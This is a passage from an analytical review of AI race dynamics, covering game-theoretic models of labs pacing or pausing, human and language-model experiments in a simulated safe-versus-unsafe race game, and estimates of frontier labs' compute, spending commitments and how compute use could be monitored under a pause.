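As labs get faster at detecting whether a rival has stopped, coordination can become harder before it becomes easier. If both labs are due to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces what a lab loses by waiting, which undermines a simultaneous stop. But it also makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

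In the same example, suppose each lab thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the labs can still stop together. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Faster detection can prevent the labs from stopping together only when each thinks the chance that the other is willing to stop is between about 7 and 12 per cent, though this range would differ with other inputs.

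### When labs can pause and resume

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when the labs stop. If existing models remained dangerous, a lab that stopped would avoid only the risk added by its next model. Fudenberg and Koh note that the labs would then never stop racing if the hazard were high but constant. A pause makes more sense if safety research can catch up in the meantime.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two labs that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than a racing lab. Danger begins when the best model passes the threshold, and it stays the same or grows as the model gets further ahead. It continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A lab's own progress raises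 its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. In the racing profile, both labs always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, when the labs are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are level and above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is too far behind for waiting to be worthwhile. If one lab is behind the other, it races while the leader chooses when to let it catch up.

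The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the true hazard. Fudenberg and Koh construct the pacing profile on the condition that

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that two labs give up by pacing. When both race, each lab's profits grow at a rate of α − β, because it gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. When both pace, profits grow at only *g* times that rate. Pacing is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is at least as large as the lost growth.

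If *g* is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.04, with time in years, a year of full-speed progress raises a lab's own profits by about 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 4 per cent. Profits then grow by 6 per cent a year if both labs race and 3 per cent if both pace. The condition is met when the effective hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, or 3 per cent a year.

The cutoff is higher, at (1 − *g*)α, for a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not the leader slows down, so β does not affect the cutoff. Slowing to the threshold speed reduces the leader's annual profit growth by 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The leader will slow to that speed, at least for a while, if the effective hazard is above 5 per cent a year.

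The two cutoffs create three regions. The table gives the value of each course of action in multiples of current annual profit, for labs that start level with each other at the threshold, face a constant hazard and discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which profiles can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing only |
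| 4% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 14.3 | 10.0 | Pacing only |

At 2 per cent, both labs prefer mutual racing, so they have nothing to coordinate on. At 4 per cent they are in an assurance game, and they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops. At 6 per cent a leader will slow down even if its rival always races, so racing forever is no longer stable.

None of these regions is a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab gains little by cheating when its rival sees it immediately and can respond. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes this popular label for the AI race, though it accepts it for nuclear arms races.

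Labs that start too late may not pace even if they would have done so earlier. In the 4 per cent case, if both labs were already above the threshold, they would have to pause while their profits stayed flat and the danger remained. If they are more than about one year of full-speed progress past the threshold, which means a pause of about two years, they do better to keep racing. Labs' choices therefore depend on both the region they fall into and how far safety already lags behind.

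Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because labs that keep to the threshold lose less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 3 to 1.2 per cent and from 5 to 2 per cent. But in Gan's model, where labs set their research shares only once, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets roughly 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

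### Hidden models bring back the temptation to cheat

Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far a lab has got. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when the lab deploys it, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create risk. A lab that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can react. If the rival then races too, both move at full speed and the lab that cheated keeps its lead. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

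The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the numbers used above, the labs would not pace at a hazard below 3 per cent even with no delay, and above 5 per cent they can pace however long the delay. Between those cutoffs, the limit is about 9 months at a hazard of 3.1 per cent and about 9 years at 4 per cent. Secrecy therefore matters most to labs that only slightly prefer pacing. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a lab, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

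### Which region the real labs are in

Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. If they meant it, their labs belong in the middle region, where the outcome depends on expectations, though several facts could place them in a different region.

The result depends on how fast the labs' profits grow with capability. The 10 per cent used above suits a mature company better than a frontier lab such as Anthropic, whose revenue has grown far faster. If α and β were ten times as large, the cutoffs would rise to 30 and 50 per cent a year. Labs that thought the hazard was 10 per cent a year would then prefer to race, even though most people would consider that risk intolerable. If every rate in the 4 per cent example, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the longest delay that pacing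 could survive would fall from 9 years to 11 months. The right figure for α is unknown, because revenue is not profit and some of the growth comes from customers adopting models that already exist.

The labs' beliefs about danger matter as much as the danger itself. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that everyone knows the hazard, but real labs have to estimate it. Suppose one lab believes that it is 6 per cent a year and the other 2 per cent. The second will break away from joint pacing because it expects to do better by racing, even if the first lab races too. Coordination then depends on the least worried lab. Evidence that every lab accepts, such as test results or an accident, could do more to bring about a slowdown than greater alarm at labs that are already worried.

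Slowing down together is harder when there are more labs. If each rival is independently 80 per cent likely to be willing to slow down, the chance that all of them are willing falls from 80 per cent with one rival to 41 per cent with four. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for the case of more than two labs does not remove this problem, because it assumes that every lab is known to be rational and can see immediately when another stops.

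The assumption that a disaster ends all profits favours cooperation. A lab that expected to lose only half its business would need the hazard to be roughly twice as high to prefer pacing. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only profits, and they point out that labs that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

Neither model includes a rival outside the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from what the leader has already discovered. The follower has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to draw level with a leader that had stopped. This gives the leader some room to slow down alone for a short time.

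A joint pause lasts longer but becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would catch up faster and leave the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. After about 19 months it drops below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, but the mechanism would also apply to labs that paused training while continuing to buy chips.

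Other work on international races is divided. A model published by RAND suggests that the incentives will continue to favour faster development. Stafford and Trager (2022) find that rivals can sometimes agree on a self-enforcing pact, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so neither has to rely on the other's promise. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

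## Experiments with people and language models playing AI race games

Economic models assume that labs always choose their best response to a rival. People may not, so researchers have paid people to play a simplified race. The main study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, uses a short version of a game that Han and colleagues had analysed theoretically. A follow-up study had language models play the same game.

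### The rules and the temptation

Two strangers, matched online, each run an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points that depend on both choices. The table gives the player's own points first.

| Points per round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
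|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2.0, 2.0 |

In a single round, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. Two players who both choose Unsafe also earn more than two who both choose Safe, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma and neither player has a reason to choose Safe.

The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company with the most steps at the end wins 100 points, or the two share the prize if they are level. But a winner that has played Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose all its points, including those it earned during the race, which gives companies a reason for caution. A company that finishes behind does not face this risk. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which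 the company played Unsafe. The maximum is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and the race happens to end after five rounds. If both companies always play Safe, each gets 5 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 55. If company A instead plays Unsafe in the first round only, it finishes half a step ahead and collects 106.4 points unless it suffers a setback. The chance of a setback is 12 per cent.

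| Choices in a five-round race | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 55 | 55 |
| A plays Unsafe once, B never does | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| A plays Unsafe in round 1, B in round 2 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 24 | 24 |

A company gains a lot from one risky move if its rival does not match it. The rival has a strong incentive to match it, because doing so raises its expected points from 4.6 to 49.3, but both companies then do worse than if neither had taken a risk.

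### More danger barely changed what people did

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. After every round, the players saw each other's moves, points and accumulated risk. The prize was worth £2.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent level and 56.4 per cent of the time at the 90 per cent level. A winner who played Unsafe that often had about a one in three chance of losing everything at the 60 per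 cent level and about a one in two chance at the 90 per cent level.

This differs greatly from what theory predicts for players who respond strongly to payoffs. In the researchers' model of the game, where successful strategies spread by imitation, unsafe play is very common at lower risks and drops sharply towards zero once the maximum risk passes about 60 per cent. The model comes close to the data only if people hardly copy successful strategies and often pick strategies at random.

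The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results. Unsafe play was higher in that version, at 64 per cent, which suggests that people do respond to risk when the difference is large. However, the versions ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants at the 10 per cent level and 23 per cent at the 60 per cent level. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

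### Rivals' moves mattered more than position

After finding little effect of risk, the researchers looked for other patterns. They had not registered these analyses in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely. Their most complete statistical model estimates how the odds of playing Unsafe change with the history of the race.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe |
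|---|---|---|
| Rival played Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 83% higher |
| Player is one step further ahead, after both played Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Player opened the race with Unsafe | 0.217 | 24% higher |

The response to the rival is the best supported of the three. The coefficient of 0.607 applies to a player who has just played Safe in a roughly level race. If such a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, seeing the rival choose Unsafe raises that to about 65 per cent. This resembles the tit-for-tat behaviour often seen when people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and it gives some support to models in which labs reward a rival's restraint and race when it races.

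But part of the association may arise because some pairs play Unsafe more than others, which would make one player's move predict the other's even if neither is responding. The researchers had planned a different statistical model, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that model the coefficient is less than half as large, at 0.282, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

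The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead is associated with less unsafe play only among players who have just played Safe. For a player who has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate becomes positive, at about +0.17 per step. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all histories, it was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The negative coefficient in the table is barely significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move.

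The rules may also explain why people who are behind play Unsafe. A loser never suffers a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can collect the higher points for Unsafe at no risk. At the 90 per cent level, a player can even score more by staying behind on purpose. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then plays Unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points in an average race of nine rounds. A player who plays Unsafe from the start shares the prize but can expect only 6.8 points because of the risk of a setback. A real lab that cut its precautions while trailing could still cause a disaster, so the game understates the risk of unsafe play by those who are behind.

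An unsafe opening may reflect a player's lasting tendency, or it may influence later choices in the race. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The coefficient is also uncertain, and is not statistically significant in the fullest regression model.

### Why this does not measure the effect of competition

Everyone in the experiment had a rival and the same prize to win, and the researchers varied only the maximum risk. Testing whether competition makes people less careful would have required a comparison group that played alone, or one whose prize did not depend on finishing first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recommends policies that reduce competitive pressure, but nobody played under less pressure, so that advice rests on theory and on how players responded to each other.

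Reckless players also risked only their own earnings, whereas the main worry about frontier AI is a disaster that harms rivals and the public too. If the risk were shared, players might hold back together, or each might ignore the harm they did to the other, and this experiment can't show which.

The experiment also did not test coordination in the usual sense, because players could not talk, make an agreement, call in an inspector or penalise a cheat except by playing Unsafe themselves. Real labs can negotiate much more than this. The players could also observe each other perfectly, while real labs see much less of what their rivals do.

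The players were in their twenties on average, made decisions alone and played for a few pounds. A lab's chief executive answers to a board, investors and staff, and knows far more about the technology. Small stakes might encourage people to gamble, but they also remove the fear of ruin that could drive a real company to take risks. These differences make it hard to say whether labs would be more or less careful than the volunteers.

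Tabletop exercises include some of what the game leaves out. Participants, often including policy experts, play governments and AI developers, and facilitators decide the results of their moves. The players can bargain, form alliances and break promises, so an exercise may reveal a problem that nobody had thought to model. But each exercise combines many decisions by a small group, usually without a comparison group, and its outcome depends partly on how the organisers wrote the roles and what they believe about AI. The exercises are therefore more useful for finding possible routes to a race or an agreement than for estimating how likely either is.

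### Language models in the same race

Language models are an attractive substitute for volunteers because experiments with them are cheap to repeat. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), a team that included both researchers from the human experiment, gave the two-player game to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The models differed in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human figure of 56 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

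Players with similar average behaviour can make their decisions very differently. Pham and colleagues tested which facts about a race best predicted each player's next move. For people, the rival's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight, although predictions using all the facts were only slightly better than guesses. For GPT-5.4-nano, the model with the most human-like average, the rival's previous move accounted for 7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Because its opponent was another copy of the same model, their moves changed together without either having to react to the other, which made Claude Opus 5 falsely appear to respond strongly to its rival.

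People also varied far more than Claude Opus 5 did. A computer program sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. The human participants showed all eleven, while every race Claude Opus 5 played fell into two of them. Running one model many times is therefore a poor way to simulate an industry whose leaders disagree about risk.

The wording of the instructions could affect a model's play more than any other factor. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to unsafe play. A model told to be bold is following an instruction, so its choices are weak evidence of how competition would affect a company.

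### Adding more players

Most economic models predict that a race becomes more dangerous as more labs join. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI language models, and found that adding players had no consistent effect.

| Share of choices that were Unsafe | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three players | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four players | 26.8% | 87.0% |
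| Five players | 21.9% | 84.0% |

This is weak evidence against the prediction because each model played only ten races for each combination of group size and risk level, and adding players also changed the points available and lengthened the instructions. GPT-5.4-nano already played Unsafe so often that an increase would have been hard to detect.

In the larger races, too, the link between a company's position and its risk-taking is difficult to interpret. When the instructions did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, consistent with the theory that falling behind encourages risk-taking. When they described a bold executive, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). This is probably because playing Unsafe moves a company forward, so the companies in front tend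 to be those that were already taking more risks. The same problem affects the human data, because players' positions also resulted from their own earlier choices.

### Knowing the rules without following the race

A language model can return a valid move without understanding what the move will do, so Pham and colleagues questioned a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. It was much less accurate on the calculations a player needs to decide whether a risk is worth taking. It correctly worked out the current state of the race 37 per cent of the time, updated the state after a new move 22 per cent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time.

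The model's choices also depended on the story around the game. When the game was presented as a technology race, the model played Safe every time at all three levels of risk. With other stories and identical rules, it played Unsafe in up to about a third of decisions. In these tests the researchers labelled the options P and Q instead of Safe and Unsafe. Swapping the letters changed the results, and the differences between stories appeared only when P meant Safe.

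Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, and larger models may keep track of the race much better. Unless researchers ask those models the same questions, they can't tell whether a model played Safe because it had weighed the danger or simply because it preferred the word "Safe".

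## How labs obtain and divide computing power

Labs have unequal amounts of compute, unlike the volunteers in the race experiment, who all had the same means of moving forward. Labs' contracts for compute also affect how much a pause would cost them.

### How much compute each lab uses

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover the chips, owned or rented, that five labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

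| Lab | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI unit | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI may have had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders cannot see how many of each company's chips go to frontier AI rather than to advertising, cloud customers and other business.

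The figure for Anthropic relies heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. OpenAI may be biased about a rival, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the memo conflicts with other evidence. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

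OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. Anthropic's spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's, which is growing about threefold a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

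Even so, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five labs together were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. The five medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the higher figure and 51 per cent of the lower one, so the labs' share was likely, but not certainly, below half.

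For now, a lab can therefore expand by outbidding companies that are not its rivals, but this may not last. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. A lab could then grow faster than the world's supply only by taking chips from its main rival. The market is already tight. Chip rental prices had risen about 30 per cent in 2026 by May, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold.

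### Customers and researchers need the same chips

Labs can usually use the same chips to serve customers, research capabilities or research safety, so when chips are scarce, each use leaves less compute for the others. Serving customers brings in money immediately, while capabilities research may bring in more later by producing a better model. Safety research may prevent a disaster or make a model easier to sell, but its benefits are harder to measure and partly go to people outside the company.

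Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute, so most of the available figures come from leaked or reported accounts.

| Lab and period | Research and development | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $7.3 billion | $2.4 billion | about 75% |

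The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents that its investors saw in September of that year, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI was spreading some research costs over two years. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's late-year projections.

The 2026 figure is probably too high. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, or $12.1 billion in all. But Forlini put the company's total compute cost in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, when Anthropic was much smaller. The $9.7 billion is more likely the total for all uses. Subtracting the cost of serving customers leaves about $7.3 billion, most of it presumably for research.

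These shares fit Gan's assumption that racing labs put about half their compute into capability research, but they change quickly. OpenAI's research share fell by about a third in a year, probably because its products needed more chips. Its research compute still grew, because its total compute grew enough to make up for the smaller share.

### The safety share and OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

None of these splits separates safety research from the rest of R&D. Anthropic has published a rare direct figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. If research takes three quarters of Anthropic's compute, safety work used between 4 and 5 per cent of the total. A single week may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety.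 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect such figures to change if labs coordinated on slowing down.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured to this work over the same period.

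In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned earlier that month, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

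OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. A fifth of the 103,000 H100-equivalents it had at the end of that year would be about 21,000, which is 5 per cent of what it had a year later and just over 1 per cent of what it had after two years. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the pledge covered more compute, but it would still have shrunk as a share of the total. That share was shrinking when the reported refusals occurred.

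Leike's account fits the view that commercial competition takes compute away from safety. But the team may also have lost influence because Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Outsiders could not have shown that OpenAI was behind on its pledge, because it had not published a yearly schedule and the four years were far from over. A pledge that outsiders could check would need to specify a share of current compute, a date and a definition of safety work.

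That definition is hard to write because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, can make a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule that still works if companies relabel their research to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The simplest rule would count everything a lab does as capability research, but it would give labs no reason to move chips to safety work.

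### Bills that continue through a pause

Anthropic's contracts illustrate how buying compute in advance can push a lab to keep releasing models. The company orders capacity long before it knows how much its customers will use. The total it has committed to spend depends on which leases are counted. A November 2026 amendment to its prospectus put all purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

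About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so its revenue has to grow to cover these payments alone. In *Anthropic, Amended*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) projected revenue for the same twelve months of $82 billion if growth slows and $194 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. In the slower case, the payments would take 87 per cent of revenue.

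Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, Kahn reported. Many of its customers can leave at short notice, so a late release can reduce its revenue while its bills stay the same. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute. If its compute spending stayed the same, that share would rise to 73 cents if a pause cut revenue by a fifth, and to the full dollar if it cut revenue by 42 per cent.

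But a lab can pause capability research without pausing sales. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a form of pacing in which labs move compute from risky research to serving customers or making AI safer. Demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so a lab that moved its research chips to serving customers could probably sell much of the extra capacity, and a short pause might even raise its profits. Customers would begin to leave later, when rivals released better models. Purchase commitments are therefore a stronger argument against a long pause by one lab than against a short one. They matter less if all labs pause together, because customers then have no better model to switch to.

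The commitments are also less rigid than the headline total suggests. An earlier amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or came with a right to cancel. This flexibility would help little with a pause in the near future, since Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due before October 2027. Anthropic also plans to order the chips for some of its own data centres only when it is more certain of its needs.

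OpenAI depends more on investors. Its research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, more than its revenue of $13.07 billion, and it made an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to TechSpot. Pausing research would remove much of that loss if OpenAI could cancel its research spending at will. But $10.59 billion of that spending went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing infrastructure at the time, and OpenAI would still have to pay any part it had committed to in advance. It would also have to persuade investors to keep funding a company that had stopped improving its main product.

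Google and Meta would have more options during a pause, because they own most of their chips and have other uses for them. Google already gives about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs many chips to choose what its users see. Both would still lose their place in the AI market, but they could use the idle chips elsewhere in the company. Two labs that feared AI equally might therefore disagree about a pause because one rented its chips and the other owned them.

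This chain of incentives is plausible, but the accounts do not show that any lab has released a model early to pay for compute. Causation may also run the other way, since a lab that already intends to race will order more chips. Signing the contracts makes it more expensive for a lab to change its plans, whatever its original reasons.

### Renting chips from a rival

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of its data centres in Memphis, and part of a second site, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, close to half of what SpaceX's AI unit used at the end of 2025. A month later SpaceX announced a similar deal with Google.

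| Terms | Anthropic, as of June 2026 | Anthropic, as of October 2026 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion at full delivery | $920 million |
| End date | May 2029 | during 2029 | June 2029 |
| When 90 days' notice becomes possible | after three months | after January and March 2027 | 2027 |

The terms for Anthropic come from both companies' filings, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared. *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (Tech Times, 2026) put Google's deal at about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Google could have cancelled if SpaceX had not provided access to the chips by the end of September, with a month's grace. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has since said that Google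 wants more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

The companies do not seem to have made these deals out of a wish to cooperate. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips. A passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026) confirms that it kept training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Renting the older site to a competitor brought in income from a data centre that was hard to use with the others.

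The two companies soon came to depend on each other. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.0 billion. Anthropic disclosed that it had spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter, about half of its total compute cost, without naming the supplier. If both figures refer to the same deal, that half went to SpaceX, a rival.

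In Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs are more careful when a rival's success bothers them less. SpaceX now earns money when Anthropic does well, as do the cloud companies that own shares in Anthropic. That could soften the rivalry. But SpaceX has a reason to oppose any pause that would make Anthropic rent less computing power. It told regulators that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. Chips that a cautious lab gives up can therefore speed up a less cautious one, unless a common rule limits all labs.

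There is little sign that this dependence has changed how either company behaves. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that the deal grew despite Musk's public criticism of Claude, Anthropic's model. There is also no public evidence that SpaceX has used its position to influence Anthropic's safety policies or releases. However, this has hardly been tested, because neither company can give notice under the October terms until 2027. After that, SpaceX could withdraw the chips within about three months, either to hurt a competitor or, in principle, to punish a lab that broke an agreement.

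### Chips are easier to count than to monitor

The need for so much compute could also help labs coordinate. Frontier labs mostly use chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, in data centres that draw enough electricity to attract attention. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can use compute to see what developers are doing, direct resources towards safer uses and enforce bans. Labs in an assurance game need this visibility into each other's work.

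Labs already gather some of this information about each other. OpenAI, for example, has estimated Anthropic's capacity. Forlini reported that Anthropic has warned that its cloud suppliers, which are also competitors, may "gain insight" into its compute needs. These suppliers could notice a sudden expansion before the public does. But no single supplier sees all of Anthropic's computing, because Anthropic spreads its work across several clouds and types of chip.

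The number of chips a lab has also does not show how it uses them. A lab could promise to stop capability research and continue it on chips that it said were serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job, with the chip-hours it used, and publish the share that went to capabilities. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They acknowledge that basic logging would not withstand determined cheating, but think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That error would be tolerable for a cut this large, but a lab that promised a much smaller cut could skip most of it without being detected.

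### Whether compute decides the race

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, challenged the idea that the lab with the most chips will win, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, saying that many of them took far fewer.

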